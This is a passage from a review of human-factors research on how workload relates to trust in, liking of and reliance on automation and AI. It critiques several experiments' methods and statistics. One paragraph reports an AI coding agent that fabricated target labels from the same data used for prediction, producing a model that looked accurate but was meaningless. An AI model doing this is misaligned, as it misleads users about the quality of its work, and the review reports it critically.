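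If the two attitudes are as separate as they appear, the effort-saving explanation of reliance needs one version for using automation and another for not checking it. One person may hand over tasks to save effort and still check the results, while another may use automation no more than average but never check it.

### Frustration in the NASA-TLX

Workload questionnaires also partly measure feeling. One of the six NASA-TLX scales is frustration, which people rate by how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt, rather than secure, gratified, content, relaxed and complacent. Security and contentment are close to what researchers mean by affective trust. An aid that keeps producing error messages could raise users' frustration and lower their liking for it without otherwise making the task more demanding.

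The overlap alone can produce a correlation between workload and liking. Suppose liking correlates at −0.5 with frustration and not at all with the other five scales, and the six scales have equal variances and correlate at 0.3 with one another. The plain average of the six ratings will then correlate with liking at −0.5 / √15, or about −0.13, which would be statistically significant with about 230 people. If everyone gave frustration the maximum weight of 5 and the other scales weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the correlation would be about −0.24. A researcher could conclude that busy people like a system less, even though liking was unrelated to mental demand, time pressure or effort.

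The overlap does not always have this result. In Merritt's thesis, one of the five statements about wanting an easier task was also about frustration, but the total score was almost unrelated to liking. Students may have been frustrated with the blurry images rather than the detector. Still, a researcher testing whether workload affects feeling should report frustration separately and check whether the result holds for the other five scales.

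### Does asking about trust change reliance?

Psychologists have found that answering questions about a behavior can change the behavior. They call this the question-behavior effect. If a screener follows a detector more closely after saying they trust it, measuring trust before reliance may partly create the link that studies report.

In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) had 149 people classify patterns in pictures with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers varied whether participants rated their trust before the first or the second block of the task, and whether the questionnaire was short or long. Neither the timing nor the length of the questionnaire affected how often participants agreed with the AI or how long they took.

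With about 75 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller effect. The result is reassuring for studies like Merritt's, in which participants rated their trust and liking repeatedly. But participants in this experiment spent only a few minutes on pattern recognition with an unfamiliar AI, and the result may not hold when people rate a system they feel strongly about.

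Trust ratings also had low correlations with how much people depended on the AI. Participants instead followed it about as often as its stated reliability warranted. Schrills and colleagues question whether trust is a general predictor of dependence. The correlations may be low because people who know a system's accuracy have less need to consult their own attitude toward it. But Merritt also told her students how accurate the detector was, and their trust before the task still had a correlation of 0.30 with their use of it.

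## Experiments that raise the user's workload

The complacency questionnaire asked people to imagine being busy, and Merritt's thesis gave every student the same single task, so neither varied people's actual workload. To test how workload affects trust and reliance, an experimenter has to make some people busier than others while keeping the machine's performance the same. Researchers have done this by giving people more things to control, making a second task harder, setting a time limit, or having people hold something in memory while they decide. These methods burden people differently, since a time limit can make it impossible to work out an answer alone, whereas a memory task leaves people the time but takes some of their attention.

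### More aircraft to direct and an aid under suspicion

For a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, Daly (2002) had 40 people, mostly Air Force graduate students or officer cadets, direct aircraft against an attacking force in a military simulator. The software recommended where to send each aircraft. Participants could accept a recommendation with one click, or accept all current recommendations at once with a menu command. Sending an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks, plus positioning it with the mouse.

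Daly divided the participants into four groups of ten. Two groups had to handle about 2.5 times as many aircraft as the other two. One light-load group and one heavy-load group also read that the system had been down after an information warfare attack and that its recommendations might be unreliable. All participants rated their trust in the system before and after the main task, and Daly measured use as the share of recommendations each participant accepted.

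| Group | Trust afterward (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Light load, no warning | 4.72 | 82% |
| Heavy load, no warning | 4.90 | 84% |
| Light load, warning | 3.54 | 42% |
| Heavy load, warning | 3.38 | 62% |

Among people who had read the warning, having more aircraft raised acceptance of the system's recommendations by 20 percentage points but did not detectably raise trust. Each group had ten people, so the size of the effect on acceptance is uncertain, and by Daly's margin of error it could be from about 2 to 37 points. Trust could have risen by as much as half a point without the experiment detecting it.

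Daly compared the groups in pairs and concluded that load moderates the link between trust and use by weakening it. A more direct test is whether load had a larger effect on people who had read the warning (20 points) than on those who had not (2 points). The difference of 18 points has a standard error of about 9.2, and the ratio of 1.98 is just below the 2.03 needed for statistical significance. The groups without a warning were also already accepting more than 80 percent of recommendations, so their use had little room to rise. Load may well weaken the link, but the experiment does not establish that it does.

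It is also unclear whether the busy people were wrong to accept more recommendations, because Daly did not report how many of the ones they accepted were bad. If most were sound, accepting them was a sensible way to keep up. Daly suggested that busy people lost track of the situation and turned to the faster method to feel in control. A simpler explanation is that each additional aircraft meant more clicks when working by hand, while the menu command still took the same effort.

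Two members of Daly's thesis committee, David Biros and Gregg Gunsch, published a paper with him in 2004 that probably reports the same experiment. Other researchers cite the paper as evidence that people rely more on automation when their workload is higher. In the thesis, only people who had reason to doubt the system relied on it more when their workload was higher.

### A second task that competes for attention

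Daly's participants were doing the same task that the software could do for them. In many jobs, though, the automation handles one task while the person does another. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports an experiment in which 96 people supervised three automated displays, which were right 70, 85 and 95 percent of the time. Everyone worked under both low and high workloads, and they were worse at detecting the automation's failures when the workload was high. They also overlooked about 2.5 times as many of the automation's misses as of its false alarms.

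Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the three displays, and they detected failures about equally well on each. Operators who rationed their checks sensibly, as Moray thought they should, would have looked least at the display that was right 95 percent of the time. Participants may not have learned which display was which, or, as the researchers proposed, they may have formed one general level of trust for the whole system.

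Several experiments on load and trust use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simple flight simulation developed at NASA. A person uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a square while watching four gauges that show the temperature and pressure of two engines. A warning light is meant to come on when a gauge goes out of range. In these experiments, 30 percent of the warnings were false alarms, so the person had to check the gauges after each warning, fix any real fault and reset the light.

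Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) made the circle drift so that some participants had to correct it more often than others. These participants looked at the gauges less and trusted the warning light less, although it was just as accurate. They had less trust in the light's performance (what it does) and process (how it works), but not in its purpose (why its designers made it). The researchers reasoned that people who rarely look at a system see too little of its behavior to judge it correctly.

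The participants may also have neglected the gauges because nothing bad would happen to them if they did. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, tested this by telling half of their participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. The threat was empty, but people who heard it felt more at risk. Everyone did both an easy and a hard version of the tracking task, and the researchers analyzed the results of 38 people. These are the average ratings of trust in the light's performance, on a scale from 5 to 60:

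| Group | Easy tracking | Hard tracking |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 46.31 | 42.84 |
| Threat of repeating the experiment | 45.21 | 48.47 |

Sato and colleagues reported their evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. Researchers usually treat a factor above 3 as substantial evidence for an effect and a factor below 1/3 as substantial evidence against one. The factor was 4.6 for a difference in how load affected the two groups, but only 0.75 for the fall in trust in the group without a threat and 1.88 for the rise in the group with one. The paper's title therefore states a result that its data support only weakly.

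Participants also rated the hard tracking task about as demanding as the easy one, with average NASA-TLX scores of 51.7 and 49.8 on a scale from 6 to 126. Sato and colleagues suggested that the harder version required more joystick movement but no more thought. The experiment therefore shows more about the effect of stakes than about the effect of workload.

Their next experiment solved this problem by adding a third task, in which participants kept two fuel tanks full. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, analyzed the results of 34 students, who rated their workload clearly higher when tracking was hard. The other differences were mostly small:

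| Measure | Easy tracking | Hard tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (6 to 126) | 66 | 77 |
| Trust in the light's performance (5 to 60) | 44.18 | 41.62 |
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges | 13% | 11% |
| Time to respond to a real fault | 2.83 s | 3.34 s |
| Errors in handling real faults | 6% | 9% |

(The two trust averages appear in the wrong order in the paper, but the averages for the separate groups confirm that trust fell.)

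When students were busy, they looked at the gauges less and handled real faults less well. They also responded about half a second more slowly to the light's false alarms, but they were no more likely to mistake them for real faults. The Bayes factor of 1/3.4 is substantial evidence against an effect on these errors.

Sato and colleagues also tested whether looking at the light less makes people trust it less. They asked half of the students to track better than they had in practice, and the other half to settle for tracking worse, which would leave them more attention for the other tasks. The students who gave priority to tracking looked at the gauges 10 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the others, but the two groups' average trust in the light was almost identical, at 42.8 and 43.0.

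Hard tracking lowered trust only among the students who had settled for worse tracking, from 45.53 to 40.41. Among those who gave priority to tracking, trust was 42.82 in both conditions. There was no clear sign that load reduced looking more in one group than in the other, so something other than how much people see of the light's behavior probably affects how they rate it.

The wording of the trust questions may partly explain this. All 13 statements in the questionnaire mention performing well, as in "The automated aid's advice consistently helps me perform well." A student doing badly at tracking might agree less with these statements without changing their opinion of the warning light. Load had no clear effect on the students' answers to another trust questionnaire, which did not ask whether the light helped them perform well. But poor performance can't explain everything, since the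 students who prioritized tracking fell far short of their target when tracking was hard and still trusted the light as much as before.

In these experiments, the statements about purpose come closest to measuring affective trust. The questionnaire's designers adapted them from Madsen and Gregor's statements, and one closely resembles an item on faith. In the 2022 experiment, the Bayes factors for these statements were all between about 1/1.6 and 1.6, too close to 1 to show whether load affects this kind of trust.

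A heavier workload does not always lower trust, even in this simulation. *Number of Interrupting Events Influences Response Time in Multitasking* (2024) varied how often participants were interrupted. The number of interruptions affected how quickly they responded, but not how much they trusted the automation.

### Task difficulty and self-confidence

In the flight simulation, the warning light was always on, but difficulty might have a different effect when people can choose whether to use an aid. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, a Colorado State University dissertation (Patton, 2023), begins with earlier research showing that the difficulty of a task helps determine how much people depend on an aid that is always present. But a few studies suggested that when people can switch the aid on or off, difficulty makes no difference, and their use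 of it depends on the balance between trust and self-confidence.

The theory that people weigh trust against self-confidence offers a possible explanation. If their trust in an aid stays the same, a harder task should lead people to switch the aid on only if they become less confident of doing the task themselves. Their choice should therefore depend on how hard the task seems to them.

Patton's first experiment is consistent with this. Participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing another task, in an easier and a harder version. People with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. The harder version neither lowered participants' self-confidence nor increased their use of the automation.

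In the second experiment, participants had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels, so difficulty may have to change a lot before it affects reliance. Patton measured trust and self-confidence only at the end, so it is unclear whether they changed with difficulty.

The third experiment used the same task to compare its actual difficulty with how hard people found it. Perceived workload influenced use of the aid, as did changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence. The effect of perceived workload is less certain than an effect of assigned difficulty would be, because researchers cannot randomly assign how hard people find a task. People who find it hard may be worse at spotting hostile ships and so have more to gain from an aid.

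Patton's results conflict with Merritt's thesis, in which students' self-confidence had almost no relationship with their use of the weapon detector. One reason may be that the false feedback changed the students' self-confidence only slightly. Another may be that the difference between trust and self-confidence ratings can predict use mainly because it includes trust. A researcher can check this by entering the two ratings into the analysis separately.

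### Time pressure and mental load

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling users’ algorithm trust*, compared two ways of making people busy, time pressure and cognitive load. They first asked 488 people to rate 24 tasks that an algorithm might perform, and found that people trusted algorithms more for tasks they considered objective. They then chose weight estimation because people considered it objective and trusted algorithms and humans about equally to do it. In the next study, 51 college students estimated weights with an algorithm's advice under different levels of time pressure and cognitive load.

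Under time pressure, the students followed the algorithm more in their choices but rated their trust in it lower afterward. Yang and colleagues describe both results as changes in trust, but in the terms used here the first is a change in reliance. An experimenter who had recorded only one of these measures would have concluded that time pressure either raises or lowers trust in algorithms, depending on the measure. A further study with 54 people confirmed that time pressure had an effect and that trust changed over time.

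People may have given lower ratings because they resented depending on advice they had no time to consider, or because they used the algorithm more and so noticed more of its mistakes. Only the first explanation involves feeling, so separate ratings of how much people liked the algorithm and how accurate they thought it was would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Cognitive load had no significant effect on whether the students took the advice, but the study may have been too small to find one. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations if every student worked under every condition, or about twice that if different students worked under different loads. Researchers registered another trial, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (2026), in August.

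### How trust changes from one trial to the next

A trust rating at the end of a task says little about how a person's trust rose and fell along the way. Researchers can instead examine trial-by-trial trust, which is how each correct or wrong recommendation changes it. A simple rule from theories of learning illustrates the idea:

new trust = old trust + rate × (outcome − old trust)

Suppose trust runs from 0 to 100, and the outcome is 100 when the system is right and 0 when it is wrong. The rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly a single outcome changes trust. Here are two people who start with a trust of 60 and see the detector make a wrong recommendation followed by a correct one:

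| Moment | Rate of 0.1 | Rate of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 |
| After the wrong recommendation | 60 + 0.1 × (0 − 60) = 54 | 60 + 0.3 × (0 − 60) = 42 |
| After the correct recommendation | 54 + 0.1 × (100 − 54) = 58.6 | 42 + 0.3 × (100 − 42) = 59.4 |

The two people end with nearly the same trust, but the trust of the person with the higher rate fell to 42 in between, and that person might have switched the detector off at that point. A rating taken only at the end would miss this drop.

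If a heavy workload made trust change more slowly, a busy person's trust would stay closer to its starting point for longer. This could explain why busy people in the flight simulation trusted the warning light less. They knew the light was imperfect, so they may have started with low trust and been slow to learn that it was right 70 percent of the time. Researchers could test this by asking for a trust rating before the first warning.

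Workload could also affect learning from errors and learning from successes differently. Suppose a busy person changes their trust at a rate of 0.3 after a success but only 0.1 after an error, perhaps because they don't always notice errors. After the same two recommendations, their trust is 54 + 0.3 × (100 − 54) = 67.8, higher than at the start.

The difference matters more in the long run. Trust settles at the level where the average rise from successes equals the average fall from errors. With a system that is right 85 percent of the time, that level depends on the two rates:

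| Rate after a success | Rate after an error | Trust settles near |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 85 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 65 |

People who learn more slowly from both the system's successes and its errors take longer to reach the same level of trust, but they end up well calibrated. Those who learn more slowly only from errors end up trusting the system too much, and those who learn more slowly only from successes end up trusting it too little.

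*How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (*Human Factors*, August 2026) reports evidence that cognitive load affects some pathways of trust updating and not others when people make decisions with an AI's help. This counts against the simplest possibility, that busy people update their trust more slowly in every respect. Whether load leads to overtrust or distrust depends on the pathway it affects, as the last two rows of the table illustrate.

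Early errors seem to have a lasting effect on trust. Rejc (2026), in the University of Vienna master's thesis *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, studied people who worked with a juice-mixing machine while following instructions in augmented reality, which adds text and images to a person's view of their surroundings. In one of two studies, 18 people received guidance containing errors from a language model. Their trust fell after the early errors and then leveled off. If the later guidance was accurate, the rule with equal rates predicts that trust would have recovered, so the leveling off would suggest that people learned less from successes than from errors.

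People who trusted the guidance more also checked it less, followed it more often when it was wrong and performed worse. In Rejc's other study, 36 people worked with or without accurate guidance from the language model. Those with a higher workload trusted AI less, especially if they had the guidance.

Rejc measured workload instead of setting it, so this link between workload and trust is weaker evidence than it would be in the other experiments. A heavy workload may have lowered people's trust, but low trust may also have raised their workload, because people who distrust guidance have to check it. Only 18 people had the guidance, and in a group of that size a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant.

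### Saving effort or running short of attention

The effort-saving account holds that busy people hand over work to spare themselves, and the capacity account holds that they have too little attention left to examine what the machine does. These are the main results and the explanations that fit them best:

| Experiment | Effect of the heavier load | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Daly | More use of a distrusted system, with no more trust | Saving effort |
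| *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* | Fewer of the automation's failures detected | Limited capacity |
| Sato and colleagues, 2022 | Less checking and lower trust | Neither fully |
| Patton | More use when the difference in difficulty was large | Trust weighed against self-confidence |
| Yang and colleagues, time pressure | More reliance, then lower trust | Either |
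| Yang and colleagues, cognitive load | No significant change in reliance | Counts weakly against limited capacity |

Both accounts may be right, but about different situations. In Daly's simulator, people could choose between a slow manual method and a quick automatic one, and a heavy workload made the automatic one more attractive. In the experiment with three displays, people could only look for failures, not hand over work, and they found fewer failures when they were busy.

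Load also seems to matter less when the machine alerts the user. In the flight simulation, a false alarm turned on a light, and busy students handled these errors as accurately as before. The supervisors of the three displays also noticed false alarms much more reliably than misses, which come with no signal. Sato and colleagues left misses out of their experiments, so the flight simulation could not show whether busy students would overlook more of them. If this explanation is right, the capacity account applies mainly to errors that a person has to look for.

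Neither account explains why trust fell in some experiments when workload rose, since in both, people can change their behavior without changing their trust. If anything, someone who no longer notices a machine's errors should trust it more. The trust-updating rule can produce a fall in trust only if busy people started with low trust or missed more of the machine's successes than of its errors.

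If people skip checks only to save effort, higher stakes should make them check again. A 2019 experiment by Sato and colleagues came close to testing this. Participants made errors on 26 percent of real faults when tracking was hard and 19 percent when it was easy, although the evidence for this difference was weak (a Bayes factor of 1.66). The threat of having to repeat the experiment did not change this gap (a Bayes factor of 1/3, which is evidence of no effect). This slightly favors the capacity account, but the load was too light for participants to notice, and an hour of extra work is a small penalty compared with what a pilot risks by ignoring a failing engine.

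## Whether trust and use of automation lower workload

If busy people hand work to a machine to save effort, their workload should fall, and companies sell automation on that promise. Lower workload could also explain how trust improves performance, because people who trust a system use it more and can give the attention they save to the rest of their work. Merritt found no link between use and workload in her thesis, but her students had only one task, while pilots, drivers and office workers usually have several.

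### Aviators with four tasks and optional automation

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators did four tasks at once in a version of the flight simulation that Sato and colleagues had used: tracking a target, monitoring the aircraft's systems, handling communications and managing resources. They could switch automation on or off for each task, and a prompt suggested it when their performance on a task fell below a threshold. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70 percent reliable and two with automation that was 90 percent reliable.

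Ranes and colleagues measured three behaviors that most studies combine. Delegation is switching the automation on without a prompt, compliance is switching it on after a prompt, and reliance, which they define narrowly, is the share of time the automation is on.

Aviators scored higher when they left the automation on longer, by 1.06 points for every 10 percent more use. They rated their workload on a slider several times during each trial, and these ratings were not significantly related to how much they used the automation (p = .957). Feeling less busy is therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores. A simpler explanation is that the automation did part of the work that the simulator scored.

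How informative this null result is depends on the units the model used for reliance. The estimated effect on workload was −0.059, and the p-value implies a standard error of about 1.1. If the model used a fraction from 0 to 1, as the report's graphs do, going from no automation to constant automation would change the workload rating by about 2 points at most. If it used steps of 10 percent, the change could be as large as 20 points, and the study would provide little evidence about whether automation relieves workload.

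The aviators also chose when to use the automation, which could hide a real reduction in workload. Ranes and colleagues used mixed-effects models, which are regressions that give each person their own baseline, so an aviator who finds everything demanding does not distort the results. These models do not correct for aviators turning the automation on when they were busiest. If automation lowers workload by 5 points, but aviators use it mainly when their workload is 5 points above normal, their ratings will be the same with and without it. There is some reason to suspect this happened, because the average workload rating was 20.8 on tasks where aviators followed a prompt and 15.9 on tasks where they did not.

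Ranes and colleagues conclude from that difference that high workload makes people comply. But every trial mixed easy and hard stretches, and they compared only two orders of difficulty, which made no difference to use. The result on compliance therefore rests on how busy the aviators said they were. It may also come partly from the prompts, which appeared only when performance had dropped. If tasks without a prompt counted as tasks without compliance, busy aviators would seem more compliant just because they received more prompts.

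The aviators' general trust in machines, measured before the first trial, predicted their trust in this automation after each trial (p = .047). Neither kind of trust predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. But a study of only 17 people would usually miss a correlation like the 0.30 between trust and use in Merritt's thesis.

The type of task did predict delegation, with aviators mostly handing over tasks that need constant adjustment. Out of 68 trials (17 aviators with four each), they delegated resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24.

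Aviators also spent more time using automation when they delegated to it than when they complied with a prompt to use it. Ranes and colleagues see this as evidence that people rely more on automation when they feel in control. The timing of the prompts could also explain it, since an aviator who waits for a prompt switches the automation on later, with less of the trial left.

### When people choose help and when researchers assign it

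Random assignment avoids the problem that people ask for help when they are busy. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 people on short tasks, such as finding a spelling mistake or summarizing an article. In one of them, they randomly assigned 1,001 people to work alone or with a chatbot. In another, 498 people could decide for themselves on each task. Everyone rated their effort on a seven-point scale based on the NASA-TLX:

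| Use of the chatbot | Effort alone | Effort with chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 2.36 | 1.74 | −0.62 |
| Chosen | 1.99 | 2.11 | +0.12 |

People probably chose the chatbot more often for tasks they found hard. They used it on 57 percent of the more difficult tasks and 38 percent of the easier ones. This could help explain the second row, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that AI help can backfire. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the gap between the rows doesn't measure this selection exactly. Still, it shows that a study can miss a real reduction in workload if participants choose when to use the system, as the aviators did.

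The chatbot reduced perceived effort by less than people expected. A separate group predicted that it would cut effort by 0.90 points and save 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which was not a statistically significant difference, and on the easier tasks people with the chatbot were 10 seconds slower. People can therefore feel that a task takes less effort even when they don't finish it faster. The aviators' scores also improved without a drop in how hard the work felt.

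Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, and dealing with the answer took another 37.6. People copied 41% of the prompts straight from the instructions, so even those who wrote nothing of their own spent time asking. These tasks take less than five minutes, and the time spent prompting should matter less when the AI takes over hours of work.

### Trust and a lighter workload

Trust could lower workload even if it does not change how much people use a system, because people who trust it may worry about it and check it less. Saito and Yamada (2026), in *Performance Trust in AI Reduces Cognitive Workload*, looked for this link among 23 employees who used an image generator to illustrate ideas for new services. In one condition, participants pressed a button and the system used a fixed prompt, while in the other they wrote the prompts themselves. Each participant worked on two themes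 in each condition and could retry up to five times per theme. They rated their workload by marking how much fuel was left in a picture of a gas tank, and rated the system on eight words such as "reliable" and "capable".

People who trusted the system's performance more reported less workload. The correlation was −0.398, so trust and workload share about 16 percent of their variation. In a structural equation model that controlled for condition and theme, the coefficient for trust was −0.385. That model explained 35 percent of the variation in workload, including the effects of condition and theme.

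The study had only 23 people, fewer than its statistics suggest. The correlation between workload and the word "predictable" was −0.247, which would be far from significant with 23 people. The paper's p-value of .018 fits about 92 ratings, or four from each person, but four ratings from one person are less informative than one rating from each of four people. If each person counted once, the overall correlation of −0.40 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.70 to just above zero.

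The title also implies that trust has a causal effect, which the study's design cannot establish. Someone who gets a good picture on the first attempt has less work to do, and more reason to call the system capable, than someone who needs five more attempts. Low workload could therefore raise trust, or the quality of the pictures could affect both.

Saito and Yamada measured only trust in performance and left moral trust to future work, so their study cannot show whether affective trust matters. Their items on reliability and competence were so closely related that a model separating them gave unstable results.

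Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, came closer to measuring affective trust. Twenty professionals at a large technology company rated their trust in AI and their comfort with delegating to it, then had 30 minutes to do a data-science task with an AI coding agent. Those with higher ratings reported less cognitive load afterward, but the correlation (−0.39) was not statistically significant (p = .087). They were also much more confident in their work (correlation 0.68), though it was no better than the other participants' work.

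Participants gave these trust ratings before the task, so an easy session can't have produced the trust. But participants who knew more about data science also tended to trust AI more (a correlation of 0.51), and the task may have been easier for them. The load score also included frustration, so a dislike of delegating may have raised the score. One designer with the lowest trust in the group said of the agent, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." She rated her load at 4 out of 5 and her confidence at 1.

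In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers with high trust averaged 4.24 on the NASA-TLX workload scale and drivers with low trust averaged 4.88. The high-trust group reported lower mental demand (3.83 against 5.58) and effort (3.96 against 5.63), but the groups did not differ significantly in frustration. This is more consistent with trusting drivers spending less effort on checking than with their feeling calmer.

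If trust itself lowers workload, an experiment that raises trust should also lower workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* varied how reliable and how transparent automated advice was. More reliable advice raised average trust from 2.30 to 3.14, more than one standard deviation, but had no significant effect on workload. More transparent advice lowered workload from 57.6 to 53.0 without changing trust. If the correlation of about −0.4 in the image study were causal, the increase in trust should have lowered workload by nearly half a standard deviation. The actual difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which could be due to chance.

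*Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026), a study of people controlling a robot arm, found a similar pattern. Trust and cognitive load had a correlation of −0.49 within each condition. But people had a lower load with a touchscreen than with a joystick, and they trusted the joystick slightly more. The reasons some people have both more trust and less load than others may therefore have little to do with how a design change affects trust and load.

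### An AI teammate that lowered both trust and load

Pan, Xiong and Kong (2025), in *Collaboration Satisfaction in Human–AI Teams*, asked whether trust and workload have opposite effects on people's satisfaction. They randomly assigned 100 participants to 20 teams of three people or 20 teams of two people and an AI. Each team had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking of 15 supplies for an earthquake zone. The AI posted seven scripted messages during the discussion and never answered anyone.

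On seven-point scales, people with an AI teammate reported less trust in their team (3.80 against 4.53) and less cognitive load (4.35 against 5.17). Pan and colleagues conclude that the lower trust reduced satisfaction and the lower load raised it, and that these effects canceled out.

The data do not support the conclusion about satisfaction. All four satisfaction questions were about the AI, such as whether the participant was satisfied with "the AI's performance in team tasks". The 60 people in all-human teams had no AI to rate, so their answers cannot be compared with the other participants'.

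The paper's statistics are also inconsistent, because the reported indirect effects do not equal the products of their two steps. The AI's effect on trust (−0.102) times the effect of trust on satisfaction (0.213) is −0.022, but the paper reports −0.065. For cognitive load, the product is −0.158 × −0.172 = 0.027, but the paper reports 0.042. The confidence interval for the indirect effect through trust does not contain the reported estimate.

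The differences in trust and load are more believable, but they may have little to do with AI taking over work. The load questions were about how hard it was to deal with other members' opinions and suggestions, and a team of two people and a bot that posts seven messages has fewer opinions to deal with than a team of three people. The trust questions were about whether members would support one another and act responsibly, which people would not expect of a teammate who ignores every message. A third human who posted seven prepared remarks and never replied might have had the same effects.

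Even so, the experiment shows that workload and trust can both fall at once. As in the other studies, individuals with more trust still reported less workload (a correlation of −0.43).

### The work of supervising a machine

Automation may also fail to lower workload because it replaces one kind of work with another. A driver who stops steering has to watch the road and the car's behavior instead. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, comparing ordinary driving with systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Mental workload did not differ significantly between the two, but drivers using automation were more likely to look away from the road and do other things.

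Individual studies in the analysis disagreed, partly because they measured workload differently. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, had 16 people drive a Tesla on Dutch highways with and without automation. Tesla owners rated their workload lower with automation, and people new to it rated their workload about the same either way. But the drivers also had to respond to sounds, and their responses indicated a higher cognitive load with automation, especially in complex traffic. Stapel and colleagues conclude that drivers underestimate the work of monitoring the car.

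In 2018, Biondi and colleagues saw drivers get worse at a response task and concluded that automation had lowered their workload. Higher workload is also a possible explanation, because a bored driver may react as slowly as an overloaded one.

Checking an AI's work can also be tiring. Engineers interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said they had to verify and justify AI-written code because they were accountable for it. One said that AI had not eased their cognitive load and that they had to work harder with it. The consulting firm BCG surveyed 1,488 US workers for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, workers who had to oversee AI closely reported 14 percent more mental effort and 12 percent more fatigue. Their jobs may have been more demanding to begin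 with. BCG also found that AI can protect workers from emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks, so the effect probably depends on which tasks it replaces and how much checking it adds.

People can avoid this work by not checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. The users said they checked its output less when they were rushed, when little was at stake or when it had worked well before. The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes when a test failed visibly, but often missed hidden mistakes and remained confident in the code.

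Some of the relief that trusting users report may therefore come from skipping checks. The professionals in the study by Ma and colleagues had to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. Left to itself, the agent made up who had left from the same data it then used for the predictions, so its model looked accurate but was meaningless. Eleven of the 15 participants who produced a trained model made this mistake. The researchers could score how well 18 participants understood their own work. The seven who understood it best had completed 30 percent of the task on average, compared with 76 percent for the other eleven. Two designers completed the whole task but could not explain how their models worked.

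## Path models in which feeling carries the effect of trust

People who trust an automated system tend to like it more and use it more, and often report a lighter workload. To find out which of these leads to which, researchers often use mediation analysis, which divides the link between two variables into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that does not. The method requires researchers to decide in advance what causes what, and they get a precise answer even if they choose the wrong order.

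### Calculating an indirect effect

Suppose trust makes people like a system, and liking it makes them use it. Path a is the effect of trust on liking. Path b is the effect of liking on use among people who trust the system equally. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of trust's effect on use that runs through liking. The direct effect is the effect of trust on use among people who like the system equally. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

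The thesis by Drzakowski supplies the numbers for an example. Among the 129 students who could leave the weapon detector off, trust before the task had a correlation of 0.30 with use and 0.39 with liking, and liking had a correlation of 0.61 with use. Path a is simply 0.39, meaning that a student one standard deviation above average in trust was, on average, 0.39 standard deviations above average in liking. Path b takes more work:

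b = (0.61 − 0.30 × 0.39) / (1 − 0.39²) = 0.493 / 0.848 = 0.58

The subtraction removes the part of the link between liking and use that exists only because trusting students did more of both. The division adjusts for the variation that liking shares with trust. The direct effect has the same form:

direct effect = (0.30 − 0.61 × 0.39) / (1 − 0.39²) = 0.062 / 0.848 = 0.07

The indirect effect of trust on use, through liking, is 0.39 × 0.58 = 0.23. Adding the direct effect of 0.07 gives the original correlation of 0.30. On this reading, about three quarters of the link between trust and use runs through liking.

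To check whether an indirect effect could be due to chance, researchers usually run a bootstrap test. They draw 129 students at random from the original 129, putting each one back, so that some students appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate a × b for this sample, repeat the process thousands of times, and take the middle 95 percent of the results as a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, they call the indirect effect significant. The test requires every student's answers, but the correlations and the sample size give a rough interval of 0.12 to 0.34.

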